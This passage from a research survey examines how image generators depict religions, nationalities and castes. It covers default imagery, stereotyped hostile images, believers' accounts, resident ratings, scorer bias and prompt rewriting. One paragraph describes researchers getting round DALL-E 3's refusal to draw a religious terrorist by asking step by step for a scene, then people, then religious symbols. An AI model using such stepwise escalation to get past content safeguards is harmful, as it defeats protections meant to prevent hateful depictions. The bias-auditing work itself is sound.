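In a later comparison by Porikli and Porikli, 83 percent of Stable Diffusion 1.5's images for neutral religious prompts were Christian, a much stronger default than in the DALL-E mini test. The two results are hard to compare. Porikli and Porikli included prompts for buildings, and a church is easier to recognise than a Christian. They also discarded abstract and distorted images, the kind that filled much of the "indistinct" column in the DALL-E mini test. Their published figures group all non-Christian images as "other", so they do not show how many were Muslim or Hindu, or whether any were Jewish.

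Porikli and Porikli also collected images from Flux-1, an open model from 2024, and from Google's image search, but they published no breakdown by faith for either. It is therefore unknown whether the newer model also shows mainly churches or whether the search engine does any better.

When given a prompt such as "a photo of a religious person", Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced people of whom 66 percent looked White and 30 percent Middle Eastern. For Flux-1, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. Neither model produced any Black or East Asian religious people, although Africa has hundreds of millions of Christians and Muslims. Nearly all the people were men and most were old, and Flux-1 produced only elderly men. DALL-E mini had produced mostly women for "religious person", though from only ten images.

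An elderly White man in a dark coat could be a priest, a rabbi or someone with no religion. Funeral images are also hard to assign to a religion. Of Stable Diffusion 1.5's funeral images, 94 percent had Western settings and the rest were uncertain. A Hindu cremation by a river therefore probably did not appear, but the Western funerals were not necessarily Christian.

Depending on the word in the prompt, the default can also be a religion other than Christianity. Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *Can Prompt Modifiers Control Bias?*, tested the prompt "monk", which could mean a Benedictine or a Buddhist. All 50 of Stable Diffusion's monks looked Asian, as did 35 of the 36 from OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Only 5 of the 52 from Adobe's Firefly looked Asian, and almost half of the 52 were women. Shin and colleagues think Adobe had taken steps against bias. The Asian-looking monks were probably Buddhist,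 but the study recorded only race, not religion.

The association was strong enough to override part of a request. For "monk who is black", Stable Diffusion again gave 50 Asian monks out of 50. DALL-E 3 gave 3 Black monks out of 53, and Firefly gave 26 out of 52. With this wording, two of the three models would almost never have produced an Ethiopian Orthodox monk. The DALL-E 3 figures are the least reliable, because Shin and colleagues asked for grids of nine pictures to save on prompts, and pictures in the same grid may resemble each other.

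A small faith's most familiar symbol can appear too often in generated images. Nieman Lab (2024) quotes a TechCrunch test in which three or four of every five Indian men generated by Meta's AI wore a turban. TechCrunch put the real proportion in Delhi at one man in 15 at most. TechRadar's *Generative AI bias may be far worse than we thought* compares the result with the 2011 census, in which Sikhs made up about 3.4 percent of Delhi's population. Other Indian men wear turbans too, and the model may have used the turban simply as a sign for "Indian", so the result does not show that it overrepresented Sikhs. An audit that counted every man in a turban as Sikh would nevertheless find Sikhs well represented.

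All of these tests used models that companies have since replaced. Newer audits tend to leave religion out. For example, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, a February 2026 audit of Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, reports gender, race and skin tone. No one seems to have published a count of the religions that the leading commercial models of 2026 show by default. Products that rewrite or refuse religious prompts could also behave differently from the models they use.

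### Hostile images

In work published in 2025, other researchers tested which religions appear in negative images. They asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3 for religious people who were terrorists, violent, selfish or disrespectful of women. They counted an image as biased if it explicitly referred to a religion, and for each description they generated images until they had 50 biased ones from each model. The table gives the percentage of all images that they counted as biased.

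| Description | DALL-E 3 | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist | 18 | 78 |
| Violent | 28 | 36 |
| Disrespectful of women | 34 | 54 |
| Selfish | 31 | 44 |

DALL-E 3's figures are lower partly because it refused some requests, and the researchers counted refusals as unbiased. In its images that showed a religion, Muslims were by far the most common group among terrorists, and Christians were the most common among violent people. Sikhs, a far smaller group, appeared in 4 of the 50 images of terrorists and 6 of the 50 images of violent people.

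A low count is good for a religion when the test asks for images of religious terrorists. Stable Diffusion 3 produced no Buddhist terrorists, and Buddhists would not consider that erasure. The numbers also do not show what the model draws by default. When DALL-E 3 refused to draw a religious terrorist, the researchers asked for a scene of terrorism, then for people in it, and finally for religious symbols. A religion appeared because they had asked for one, although the model still determined which one.

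The same study tested nine language models on 100 sentences with a missing word. DistilBERT, a small model from 2019, completed 42 of them in a way that reflected badly on Islam, while GPT-4 did so for 4. A closer analysis of age, gender and nationality covered only Christianity, Islam and Hinduism.

Earlier image models show a similar association with violence. *Language Agents for Detecting Implicit Stereotypes in Text-to-image Models at Scale* (2023) reports that prompts about violence often produced images of Muslims, among other groups. When Porikli and Porikli asked for a terrorist, 98 percent of the people generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 67 percent of those generated by Flux-1 looked Middle Eastern, far more than for "religious person". These figures measure apparent ethnicity, and many people in the Middle East are not Muslim. Still, they suggest that a group can be scarce in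 ordinary images and very common in hostile ones. An audit that pooled both kinds of image could find the group fairly represented overall.

Hostile images of Jews appeared even with neutral prompts. *Microsoft's Copilot image tool generates ugly Jewish stereotypes* (Tom's Hardware, 2024) describes months of informal tests. In Microsoft's Copilot Designer, the prompt "jewish boss" almost always produced cartoonish religious Jews surrounded by Jewish symbols, sometimes with piles of money. ChatGPT used the same image model, DALL-E 3, but first asked what the user had in mind and then drew people in business clothes around a table. Because the two tools shared a model, training data cannot explain the whole difference between their images. The article gives examples but no counts, so it does not show how common the worst images were.

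### What believers say about images of their own faith

Even inoffensive images of Jews showed little variety. In Tom's Hardware's tests, most generators showed Jews as older White men with beards, black hats and black suits, the dress of some Orthodox communities. The article cites a 2020 Pew Research Center survey in which 9 percent of American Jews identified as Orthodox. Meta's generator was the exception, often showing women and people of colour, and many of its images had no sign that the person was Jewish.

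That is realistic, since most Jews do not dress distinctively, but a user who asked for a Jewish person may think the model ignored the request. For many faiths, a model can't both make the faith recognisable in every image and show its members as they usually look. Asking for a particular scene, such as a family lighting Hanukkah candles, avoids this problem because the activity identifies the faith, whatever the people look like.

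Naming the religion in the prompt did not help much with Midjourney, a popular commercial image generator. Melo, a researcher at Victoria University who was converting to Judaism, described its images in *This is how AI imagines Jews* (The Jewish Independent, Australia, February 2025). Melo used prompts such as "Jewish Australians" and "Jewish family celebrating Chanukah on Bourke Street". The images showed mostly bearded Orthodox men, and families often consisted of a man and two children, with no woman. Melo saw only Ashkenazi Jews, whose ancestors lived in central and eastern Europe, and none who looked Mizrahi or Sephardi, with roots in the Middle East, North Africa or Spain. The absence of women is easier to verify than the absence of these groups, because appearance is an uncertain guide to ancestry.

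Melo also showed Midjourney images to participants and reports that they gave more biased answers after seeing biased images. Arguments about the harm of repeated images usually lack this kind of evidence. However, the article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

Hindus describe a similar narrowing in images of their gods. Between 2024 and 2026, Das, Kundu and colleagues interviewed 15 Hindus in Bangladesh, where Hindus are a minority, for *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (2026). One participant had seen an image of the god Rama with very pale skin, although the *Ramayana*, the epic about Rama's life, describes him as dark. The participant worried that people who rarely read scripture would come to accept the pale version as authentic. He also found that Hanuman, whom he knew as wise and compassionate, nearly always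 looked angry or ready to fight.

Another participant asked for pictures of different castes and got a man in a *pagri*, headwear he had never seen a Brahmin wear in Bangladesh. Das and colleagues see this as the system applying a North Indian idea of Hindu life to all Hindus. A participant interested in philosophy objected that the systems mostly show gods in human form and neglect the Hindu idea of a formless ultimate reality. Better data could correct the headwear, but a formless reality is harder to depict because any picture has to give it some visible form.

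The interviews show what these believers notice and why it matters to them, but not how often it happens, because the participants mostly talked about images they remembered from various tools. Not all of them were critical. One valued generated images as an aid to meditation, because a devotee pictures a chosen deity in a personal way and few people can paint that image themselves.

An older case involving Islam shows how a general symbol can replace a particular place. In a 2023 report on their work in South Asia, Qadri and colleagues included an image that Google's Parti model had made for "Baitul Mukarram National Masjid", the national mosque of Bangladesh. It showed a generic mosque with a green dome, and the real building has none of the features in the image.

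There is even less evidence on Indigenous religions. Sarhul is the spring festival of several Adivasi (Indigenous) peoples in eastern India. A participant in *Going PLACES*, reporting from Punjab on the other side of the country, tried the prompt "Sarhul festival" and said the image was inaccurate, including the clothes. People who celebrate Sarhul might have found more or different mistakes.

Religious magazines have run small tests of how image models depict denominations. In 2023, Spectrum Magazine, an Adventist publication, gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 the prompt "Seventh-day Adventism" and compared the results to a Rorschach test because viewers could read so many things into them. In a 2022 test by America Magazine, a Catholic publication, the writer used a prompt with no style filter and could make out only the crucified Jesus in the image. Neither test included any counts. The crucifix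 is a familiar Catholic symbol, but Adventists have no symbol that most outsiders would recognise, so it is harder to tell when a model has depicted them.

### Faiths that nobody has counted

For prompts that name no religion, researchers appear to have published separate counts only of Christians, Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists, and only for DALL-E mini. Nobody seems to have measured how often Jews or Sikhs appear by default. There seem to be no systematic tests for Jains, Bahá'ís, Zoroastrians, Taoists, or followers of Shinto or traditional African religions, even with prompts that name them. Some of these faiths would hardly ever appear in a fair sample of a few hundred images, so researchers would learn more by naming them in prompts and asking members to judge the images.

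Christianity has an advantage here as well. *Seeing The Words* (2025) describes an open collection of 7,116 images of biblical scenes from nine generators, and software that compares generated images with well-known paintings of the same passages. A model that imitates European church art would probably score well, while an image in an Ethiopian style might score lower even if it fitted the text equally well.

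Researchers have studied religion more in language models than in image generators, but still not much. *Religious Bias in LLMs is Significantly Understudied* (Carty, Fulda and Reade, 2026) reviewed more than 12,000 papers on bias in language models and found far less work on religion than on other targets of bias. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked language models about converting from one religion to another, then swapped the two religions. The models responded more warmly to some conversions than to the reverse. Image researchers could adapt this method by changing only the name of the faith in a prompt and comparing the resulting images.

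Gerrit W. Gong, one of the twelve apostles of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, warned that AI was amplifying religious bias on a large scale, according to Religion News Service's *AI has a bias toward Catholicism, researchers say* (2026). The article is about AI models in general, and Gong did not single out images.

People without a religion are the hardest group to count. The adjectives in the DALL-E mini test ruled most of them out, and in a picture of a street or an office, an atheist looks the same as a Christian in ordinary clothes. Generated text can include a person's affiliation. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when four language models were prompted to describe people, the people were mostly Christian or unaffiliated, and the shares of Hindus, Jews and Muslims were close to zero in most cases. For images, researchers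 could prompt for events that can be religious or secular, such as weddings, funerals and baby namings, and count how often a civil or humanist ceremony appears.

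## Which countries and ethnic groups appear, by default and on request?

A generated picture of a street or a kitchen seldom shows anyone's religion, but it usually contains clues to a country, such as roof shapes or the script on a sign. Researchers can so ask residents whether a picture looks like where they live. In 2023, *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models* reported such a survey, using images from two 2022 models, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion.

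### Ratings by residents of 27 countries

Each of the 540 participants saw 80 images of ten common things, including houses, roads, weddings and kitchens. They rated how well an image of a house, for example, reflected the houses around them, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("to a great extent"). Half the images came from open prompts such as "high definition image of a house", and half came from prompts that named the participant's own country, such as "high definition image of a typical house in Japan". The table shows the average ratings for some countries.

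| Country | Open prompt | Country named | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.54 | 0.19 |
| India | 3.24 | 3.74 | 0.50 |
| South Africa | 2.74 | 3.25 | 0.51 |
| Brazil | 2.69 | 3.70 | 1.01 |
| New Zealand | 2.23 | 3.10 | 0.87 |
| Japan | 1.95 | 3.55 | 1.60 |
| Greece | 1.94 | 3.43 | 1.49 |
| Average of all 27 | 2.39 | 3.49 | 1.10 |

When the prompt named no country, only the United States and India scored above 3. The American default was especially clear for houses. DALL-E 2's houses averaged 3.95 among participants in the United States and Canada, but 2.09 among everyone else. Once the prompt named the country, the United States lost its lead, and all 27 countries averaged between 3.10 and 3.83. Naming the country raised scores by 1.44 points for DALL-E 2 and 0.75 for Stable Diffusion.

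India's high score shows that the default did not simply follow wealth. The ratings had no correlation with income per person (-0.03) and a fairly strong one with population (0.64). But the two most populous countries also had the two highest scores, which may account for much of that correlation. Participants in some countries may also have rated more generously than those in others.

The gain from naming a country may be somewhat smaller than it looks. The prompts that named a country also added the word "typical", which could have changed the images by itself. Participants also found the images for these prompts more realistic, and said that realism moderately influenced their ratings.

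The survey provides little information about the countries that are scarcest in the training data. Basu, Babu and Pruthi tried to reach people in 88 countries but got enough answers from only 27. Fifteen of these are in Europe, and only one, South Africa, is in Africa.

### A person with no stated origin

In January 2026, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* tested open prompts for people on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. The four prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Each model made 400 images per prompt, and a face-analysis program assigned one racial label to each of the 3,200 people.

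| Label | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1,535 | 1,550 |
| Latino or Hispanic | 42 | 6 |
| Middle Eastern | 23 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 38 |
| Asian | 0 | 6 |

The program labelled 96.4 percent of the people White. It labelled only six Asian, although 59 percent of the world's people live in Asia. Chance cannot explain the zeros in a sample this large. If Black people had made up just 1 percent of Gemini's output, the probability of getting none in 1,600 images would be about one in ten million.

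The program's own errors are a more serious concern, because the skin tones match its labels poorly. Nearly 90 percent of the people generated by GPT Image 1.5 fell into the two palest of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical classification of skin. The people Gemini generated had more varied and often darker skin, even though the program labeled almost as many of them White. The program may have labeled some faces White that a human observer would have called Latino or Middle Eastern. Make-up could also explain part of the difference in skin tone, since about 94 percent of the people Gemini generated were women, often with visible blush. Even if the program's error rate were large, the ethnic mix in both models' images would still be far from that of the world's population.

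The racial pattern in GPT Image 1.5's images was stable across all four phrases, although "a human being" gave 99 percent men and "someone" gave 73 percent women. These results describe the two models at their default settings in January 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

Settings could also look Western when the prompt didn't name a location. In the 2023 study by Qadri and colleagues, the prompt "Toddler in marketplace" produced several images of white children in Western grocery stores.

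### What happens when the prompt names a region

Many users can get round these defaults by naming the place they want. *DIG In* (Hall, Ross and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this works by comparing generated images with real photographs. It prompted five models for 27 objects, such as cars, bags and stoves. One set of prompts named only the object, another added a world region and a third added a country. The photographs came from GeoDE, a collection of ordinary objects photographed by residents of six regions.

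Hall and colleagues measured realism by precision and variety by coverage, which is the share of real photographs that closely resemble at least one generated image. Both measures were similar across regions when the prompt named only the object, but when it also named a region, they were lower for Africa, East Asia and West Asia than for Europe and the Americas.

The images suggest why. When the prompt asked for cars in Africa, the models produced almost nothing but boxy off-road vehicles in rural or desert scenery, which is rare in the African photographs. Stoves in West Asia were often round basins of coal or stood outdoors. Sometimes the object was missing, as when a prompt for a bag in Africa produced only a landscape. Naming a country instead of a region usually gave more variety. Cars for African countries, for instance, included saloons as well as off-road vehicles.

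For four of the five models, naming a region in the prompt made the images less like the GeoDE photographs overall. The result for Africa reversed when Hall and colleagues compared the same generated images with photographs from Dollar Street, whose photographers deliberately sought out poor and remote homes. Naming the region then made the images of Africa more like the photographs. How well a model appears to show Africa can therefore depend on which African homes are in the reference photographs.

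### Dirt roads and stone houses

*GeoDiv* describes a newer test that does not need reference photographs. The researchers generated 160,000 images of ten things in 16 countries with four open models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, 3 and 3.5, and Flux.1 dev. Every prompt named a country. Language models wrote questions about what each image might show, such as the material of a house or the type of road in the background, and listed possible answers. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then answered the questions from the images.

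The variety of the answers to one question is

$$\text{diversity} = \frac{e^{H} - 1}{|A| - 1}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of possible answers and $H$ is the entropy of the answers given, which is zero if they are all the same. The result runs from 0, when every image gives the same answer, to 1, when all the answers are equally common. Stable Diffusion 3.5 gave 99 percent of its Egyptian houses stone walls. If the list had five materials and the remaining 1 percent of houses were all brick, the score would be about 0.01.

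Gemini also rated how wealthy each scene looked and how well kept the object was, from 1 to 5. India, Nigeria and Colombia were rated poorest, with average scores of 2.31 for wealth and 3.34 for upkeep. Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom were rated richest, with 3.53 and 4.30. Across the four models, 77 percent of the images of cars in Nigeria had a dirt or gravel road in the background, while 85 percent of those in the United States had a paved one.

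Some difference in apparent wealth is realistic, since Japan is much richer than Nigeria. The narrow range within each country is less realistic. Real photographs from GeoDE scored 0.60 for the variety of objects, compared with 0.44 for the generated images. For the mixture of worn and well-kept things, the photographs scored 0.61 and the models' images averaged 0.34. A user who asks for a car in Nigeria therefore gets a kind of car that exists there, but rarely sees the other kinds of cars and roads found there.

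The lack of variety also affected countries with plenty of training pictures. India had the lowest overall score, but Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were also near the bottom, while Egypt was at the top. This fits the near-zero recall that Basu and colleagues found for Stable Diffusion 1.3 on every continent.

Newer models have not always done better. In the tests by Hall and colleagues, two versions of Stable Diffusion 2.1 had lower realism and variety than the older version 1.5, perhaps because of extra training on attractive pictures. *GeoDiv* compared four models and found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 had the highest overall diversity and Flux.1 dev the lowest. Flux.1 dev's images looked the wealthiest and best kept, and showed a smaller gap between rich and poor countries.

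### Traditional dress on the football pitch

Clothing can also show how naming a country changes an image. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, prompted DALL-E 3 and Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro Preview for images of people from 206 countries doing five everyday activities: cooking at home, drinking coffee in a café, jogging, playing football and working on a laptop. Each model made one image per country and activity, 2,060 images in all. The 206 countries exclude South Sudan, Sudan and Myanmar because OpenAI's software blocked the prompts for them.

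In 28.4 percent of the images, at least one person wore traditional dress, though no prompt mentioned clothes. The share was 31.1 percent for DALL-E 3 and 25.7 percent for Gemini. By region, it was highest for the Middle East and North Africa, at 70.4 percent, followed by South Asia, at 65.0 percent. Alsudais also describes Sub-Saharan Africa as disproportionately affected. For low-income countries, the share was 53.3 percent.

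Traditional dress also varied by activity, appearing in 45 percent of the cooking images and 12 percent of the images of people working from home. Alsudais suggests that the home-working figure may be low because the prompt mentioned a single person. Many of these images also showed only the upper body, which makes traditional clothes harder to spot.

These figures lack a baseline, because nobody counted how often people in each country wear such clothes in a kitchen or a café. Many men in the Gulf states wear a long robe every day, so an image of a man in one may be accurate, but the same robe would be less typical in a Tunisian café. Alsudais also counted an outfit as traditional if it belonged to a neighbouring country, and counted a football image as showing traditional dress if even one spectator wore it.

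The sports images provide firmer evidence, because some clothes are plainly unsuitable for running. In 15.9 percent of the jogging and football images, at least one jogger or player wore something impractical, such as a robe or a suit. Gemini, the newer model, did worse than DALL-E 3 on this measure, at 18.2 percent compared with 13.6 percent. Because the study used only one image per activity from each model, it is informative about regions but not about any single country.

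### Automatic scorers prefer the stereotype

Developers often use software to check whether an image matches its prompt. Alsudais tested three such programs on the same images: CLIP, a similar model called ALIGN, and GPT-4.1 mini, a language model that also accepts images. All three gave higher average scores to the images with traditional dress.

| Scorer | Other images | Images with traditional dress | Chance that the traditional image wins |
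|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32.8 | 33.5 | 57% |
| ALIGN | 24.7 | 26.6 | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.4 | 80.0 | 59% |

The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen image with traditional dress outscores a randomly chosen one without it, calculated from the published effect sizes on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve. Images with impractical sports clothes also scored higher on average.

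In one sense, the scorers are working as intended. If the prompt asks for "a group of people from Morocco jogging", joggers in shorts could come from anywhere, while robes give at least a clue to the country. A scorer that checks the image against every word in the prompt will therefore rate the robes higher. When Alsudais removed the country from the text, ALIGN gave higher scores to the images without traditional dress, as did GPT-4.1 mini by a small margin. CLIP still scored traditional dress slightly higher.

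The comparison does not separate the effect of dress from the effect of country, because most images from the Middle East and South Asia showed traditional dress and most images from elsewhere did not. A scorer might give higher scores to texts that mention Yemen than to texts that mention Slovenia, regardless of dress. Removing the country names showed that they matter, but it did not show whether a Yemeni jogger in a robe would score higher than a Yemeni jogger in shorts. A fairer test would use pairs of images that differ only in clothing.

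If the preference is real, it can make the images users see more stereotyped. Suppose a model draws traditional dress 30 percent of the time, and a developer generates two images for each prompt and keeps the one ALIGN scores higher. Traditional dress would then appear in about 37 percent of the images users see. Tuning the model to get higher scores could raise that share further, and an evaluation based on ALIGN would then record the more stereotyped model as an improvement.

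### Defaults within a country's name

Naming a region or a country can replace one default with another. Qadri and colleagues studied this with 15 participants from Pakistan, 13 from India and 8 from Bangladesh. The participants discussed how media portray their cultures in a first focus group, suggested prompts in a survey, and discussed images from four models in a second focus group. Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants thought the clothes in images for "South Asian family" looked Indian. The word "Deshi", which refers to Bangladeshis, produced images of people who looked as if they came from Rajasthan in India.

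Prompts that named India's neighbours could still produce Indian imagery. Images for "Bangladeshi Language Day" contained Hindi writing instead of Bengali. Soldiers in images of the Bangladesh Liberation War wore turbans, and one participant thought they looked more like the Indian army. Other images showed white people eating street food in Lahore or celebrating Holi, the Hindu spring festival.

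When the prompt named India, participants mostly saw the culture of northern India and the upper castes in the images. Caste is a hereditary ranking that began in Hindu society. Brahmins, Kshatriyas and Vaishyas are the upper castes, and Shudras rank below them. Dalits, once called "untouchable", and the Indigenous Adivasis are outside the four ranks. For "Indian cultural dancers", the models generated classical dances such as Bharatanatyam but no folk dances of marginalised castes. The images included bhangra, which men traditionally perform, but not giddha, a women's dance.

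*Interpretations, Representations, and Stereotypes of Caste within Text-to-Image Generators* (Ghosh, 2024) measured which castes Stable Diffusion's images of Indians resemble when the prompt names no caste. Ghosh generated 100 images for "Indian person" and 100 for each of several prompts that named a caste, then used CLIP to score the similarity between the sets from 0 to 1. The "Indian person" images were more similar to the upper-caste images (0.71 to 0.77) than to those of Shudras, Dalits, Adivasis and "low-caste" people (0.37 to 0.63).

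CLIP compares whole pictures, so a different background lowers the similarity score even if the faces are alike. Ghosh therefore also looked at the images. Low-caste and Shudra people stood shirtless in fields or in front of mud houses, and Dalits often appeared in crowds that seemed to be protesting. In images of people at work, Indians whose caste was not specified typically sat at desks, while people from the oppressed castes laid bricks or gathered wood.

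The protests may come from the captions. A newspaper has a reason to mention caste when it reports on a Dalit march, but few people would mention it when captioning a Dalit family's holiday photograph. Ghosh did not examine the captions, so this is a guess.

### What participants found missing

Participants in the study by Qadri and colleagues objected as much to what the images left out as to what they showed. In images for "Daily life of a Dalit person", a Dalit academic saw dirt and hardship, but none of the songs, dances and celebrations that are also part of Dalit life. When the prompt asked for a Dalit family celebrating Diwali, the festival of lights, the model drew an upper-caste celebration, which left out what should have made the family recognisable as Dalit.

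A Pakistani participant expected images of Peshawar to show markets, frescoes and old woodwork, but saw a dusty street with a few rickshaws. Another participant pointed out that the images of Pakistani cities showed old open-air markets but no modern shopping districts. The regional festival of Rajwadi Holi did not appear. The models could imitate Monet and Picasso recognisably, but failed to imitate the painters Sadequain of Pakistan and Zainul Abedin of Bangladesh.

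An Indian participant complained that the images made Indigenous (Adivasi) villages look dirty, when real ones are clean even where people are poor. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* reports a different stereotype, based on headgear and dress, for Indigenous people in the United States and Australia, but both stereotypes leave out ordinary modern life.

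These accounts come from only 36 people, who were shown images from early models. They saw four images per prompt, which is too few to establish how often a mistake occurs. All of them had to speak English, and 17 were academic researchers. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that the group probably leaned towards well-off city dwellers, so Dalits and villagers had few chances to say what was missing from images of their own lives.

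### Where the methods disagree

Resident surveys, comparisons with photographs and automatic scorers can produce different results for the same kind of image. On average, residents of all 27 countries in the 2023 survey found that naming their country improved the images, while comparison with the GeoDE photographs suggested that naming a region usually made them worse. Part of the difference is that a region is vaguer than a country. The two methods also measure different things. A resident can find an image of a house familiar even if all the other images show the same house, but coverage, which is measured against the photographs, falls when the images are alike.

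The studies also disagree about open prompts. In the survey, American participants recognised their surroundings far more often than Japanese or Greek participants did, but in the comparison with photographs, coverage and precision hardly differed between regions. The choice of objects may explain this. The survey asked about houses, weddings and roads, which vary a lot between countries, while the photographs showed many portable things, such as bags and toothbrushes, that look much the same everywhere.

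CLIP did poorly as a substitute for residents. It correctly rated images from prompts with a country's name as more representative than images from open prompts. But when Basu, Babu and Pruthi used CLIP to choose which of two images better reflected a country, its choice matched the participants' 52.4 percent of the time, barely better than chance. They also tried to predict the ratings of new images from the ratings of similar ones, but the predictions were less accurate than giving every image a 3.

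AI scorers do better when the question is more concrete. In the checks for *GeoDiv*, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with human answers about visible details 86 percent of the time, and its wealth ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with those of people from the countries shown. GPT-4.1 mini, which gave higher scores to traditional dress, had to rate how well the whole image fitted the prompt with a single score. An evaluator who asks what the joggers are wearing can count the robes and decide separately whether there are too many. But someone still has to know which details matter, which is one reason some researchers now write their scoring criteria with the communities concerned.

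Those people are hard to find for the same countries that rarely appear in the data. The 2023 survey received two responses from Nigeria and none from Egypt or Ethiopia. *GeoDiv* could not recruit raters in Nigeria or Turkey to check Gemini's scores for wealth and upkeep. Its finding that image models make Nigeria look poor and worn therefore relies on AI scores that were not checked against the views of Nigerians.

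## What do prompt rewriting, hidden instructions and refusals change?

When someone types a prompt into a chatbot, the image model rarely receives exactly those words. A language model may first expand or translate the prompt, the company may add instructions the user never sees, and a filter may block the request. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) lists five steps around the image model: refusals by ChatGPT, classifiers that check the user's messages, blocklists of terms, a rewrite of the prompt, and a check of the finished image. OpenAI's September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes similar checks before and after the image model. Any of these steps can remove a group from an image or change how the group looks, even if the image model has learned to draw it well.

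### What the rewriter adds

*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* examines the rewriting step separately from the image model. The researchers wrote 280 short English prompts on everyday subjects, such as "a living room", across 14 areas including religion, holidays, housing and politics. They then added a country to each prompt and translated it into a language people use there, so "a living room in Italy" was in Italian. The full set had 8,960 prompts and covered 31 pairings of a language and a place, in 15 languages.

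Researchers collected rewritten prompts from three commercial systems: DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 in April 2026. DALL-E 3's rewriter turned "a person doing sports in Egypt" into a description of a runner beside the Nile with the pyramids in the background. GPT Image 1.5's rewriter placed "a lawyer in Finland" on a street of snow-dusted buildings.

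The first of the study's two scores, contextual markedness, measures how far naming a place moves the rewritten text away from the default. For a prompt $p$, a system $m$ and a place $c$, it is

$$\text{CMS}(p,m,c) = 1 - \cos\big(e(p,m,\varnothing),\, e(p,m,c)\big)$$

where $e$ turns a rewritten prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and $\varnothing$ stands for the English prompt that names no place. A score of 0 means that the two rewritten texts have the same meaning as far as the software can tell.

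The United States had the lowest average in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom, at 0.24 to 0.35. Finnish prompts about Finland scored highest, reaching 0.47 in DALL-E 3, and places in the Middle East and North Africa scored nearly as high. A high score isn't necessarily a fault, because a living room in Egypt should differ from the default. The low American scores show that a prompt with no country is treated much like one that names the United States. However, the American and British prompts were in the same language as the default, so some of the difference may come from language rather than place.

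The second score, cultural flattening, measures whether the rewriter adds the same few words whatever the prompt is about. The software lists the words that the rewriter added for each place, leaving out place names, and gives each word a weight (TF-IDF) that is high if the rewriter often adds it for that place but rarely for others. It then calculates

$$\text{Prev} = \frac{\text{added words with a high weight}}{\text{all different added words}}, \qquad \text{Spread} = \frac{\text{prompts with at least one of the top 10 words}}{\text{all prompts}}$$

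and averages the two:

$$\text{CFS} = \frac{\text{Prev} + \text{Spread}}{2}$$

A weight is high if it falls in the top quarter for that system. Swedish prompts about Finland reached 0.55 in GPT Image 1.5, and prompts about Switzerland scored above 0.48 in every system. In these Swiss and Nordic cases, only 15 to 22 percent of the added words were distinctive, but 77 to 96 percent of the prompts received at least one of the top ten distinctive words.

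The table lists words that were among the ten most distinctive for a place in all three systems, counting singular and plural as one.

| Place (language of the prompt) | Words in all three lists |
|---|---|
| Finland (Finnish) | winter, snow, snowy, pine, forest, nordic, scandinavian |
| Switzerland (German) | alps, alpine, chalet, snow, lake, meadow |
| Saudi Arabia (Arabic) | desert, palm, thobe, abaya, islamic |
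| Egypt (Arabic) | pyramid, palm, desert, galabeya |
| Romania (Romanian) | carpathian, orthodox, sarmale |
| United States (English) | suburban |

The thobe and the galabeya are long robes, the abaya is a women's cloak, and sarmale are cabbage rolls. How much the rewriter flattens a country doesn't depend on how poor it is, since Switzerland and Finland were among the worst cases. The flattening may matter less to them, because an office with snow outside the window still looks modern, while a pyramid makes a modern Egyptian seem to live in antiquity.

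Rewriters can also associate a country with a religion that the user never mentioned. "Islamic" is on all three Saudi lists, and the words for Saudi Arabia appeared across every subject the researchers tested. "Mosque" is on GPT Image 1.5's list for Egypt, but no word on any of the three Egyptian lists refers to the country's Christians. "Orthodox" is on all three Romanian lists, although the words for Romania appeared mostly in prompts where they fitted the subject. The study gives no separate scores for its 20 prompts about religion.

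### From the rewritten text to the picture

An image model might produce pyramids and snow even without prompt rewriting. To test this, the researchers gave the original prompts and GPT Image 1.5's rewritten versions to two open models with no rewriting step, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. They kept all other settings the same and had another AI model describe every image. The table gives the percentage of Flux 2 Dev's images whose descriptions contained each word.

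| Country named | Word in the description | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | union (as in Union Jack) | 11.7 | 40.1 |
| United Kingdom | rain | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| Australia | desert | 0.0 | 14.3 |
| India | kurta (a long shirt) | 7.8 | 16.7 |
| United States | suburban | 1.8 | 12.9 |

Each pair of images came from the same model and original prompt, so the rewriting must have caused these differences. The study also reports that the images' overall distance from the default rose, but that is weaker evidence. In Flux 2 Dev, the distance rose most for the United States and least for India, so it probably increases with any detail the rewriter adds, cultural or not.

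India was a partial exception. Flux 2 Dev drew bindis, dhotis and curry from the original prompts, and the rewriter added other markers, including marigolds and the Taj Mahal. In SDXL Lightning, rewriting did not significantly increase India's distance from the default, and it removed one cliché. Unpaved ground appeared in the descriptions of 6.7 percent of the Indian images from original prompts and in none of those from rewritten prompts.

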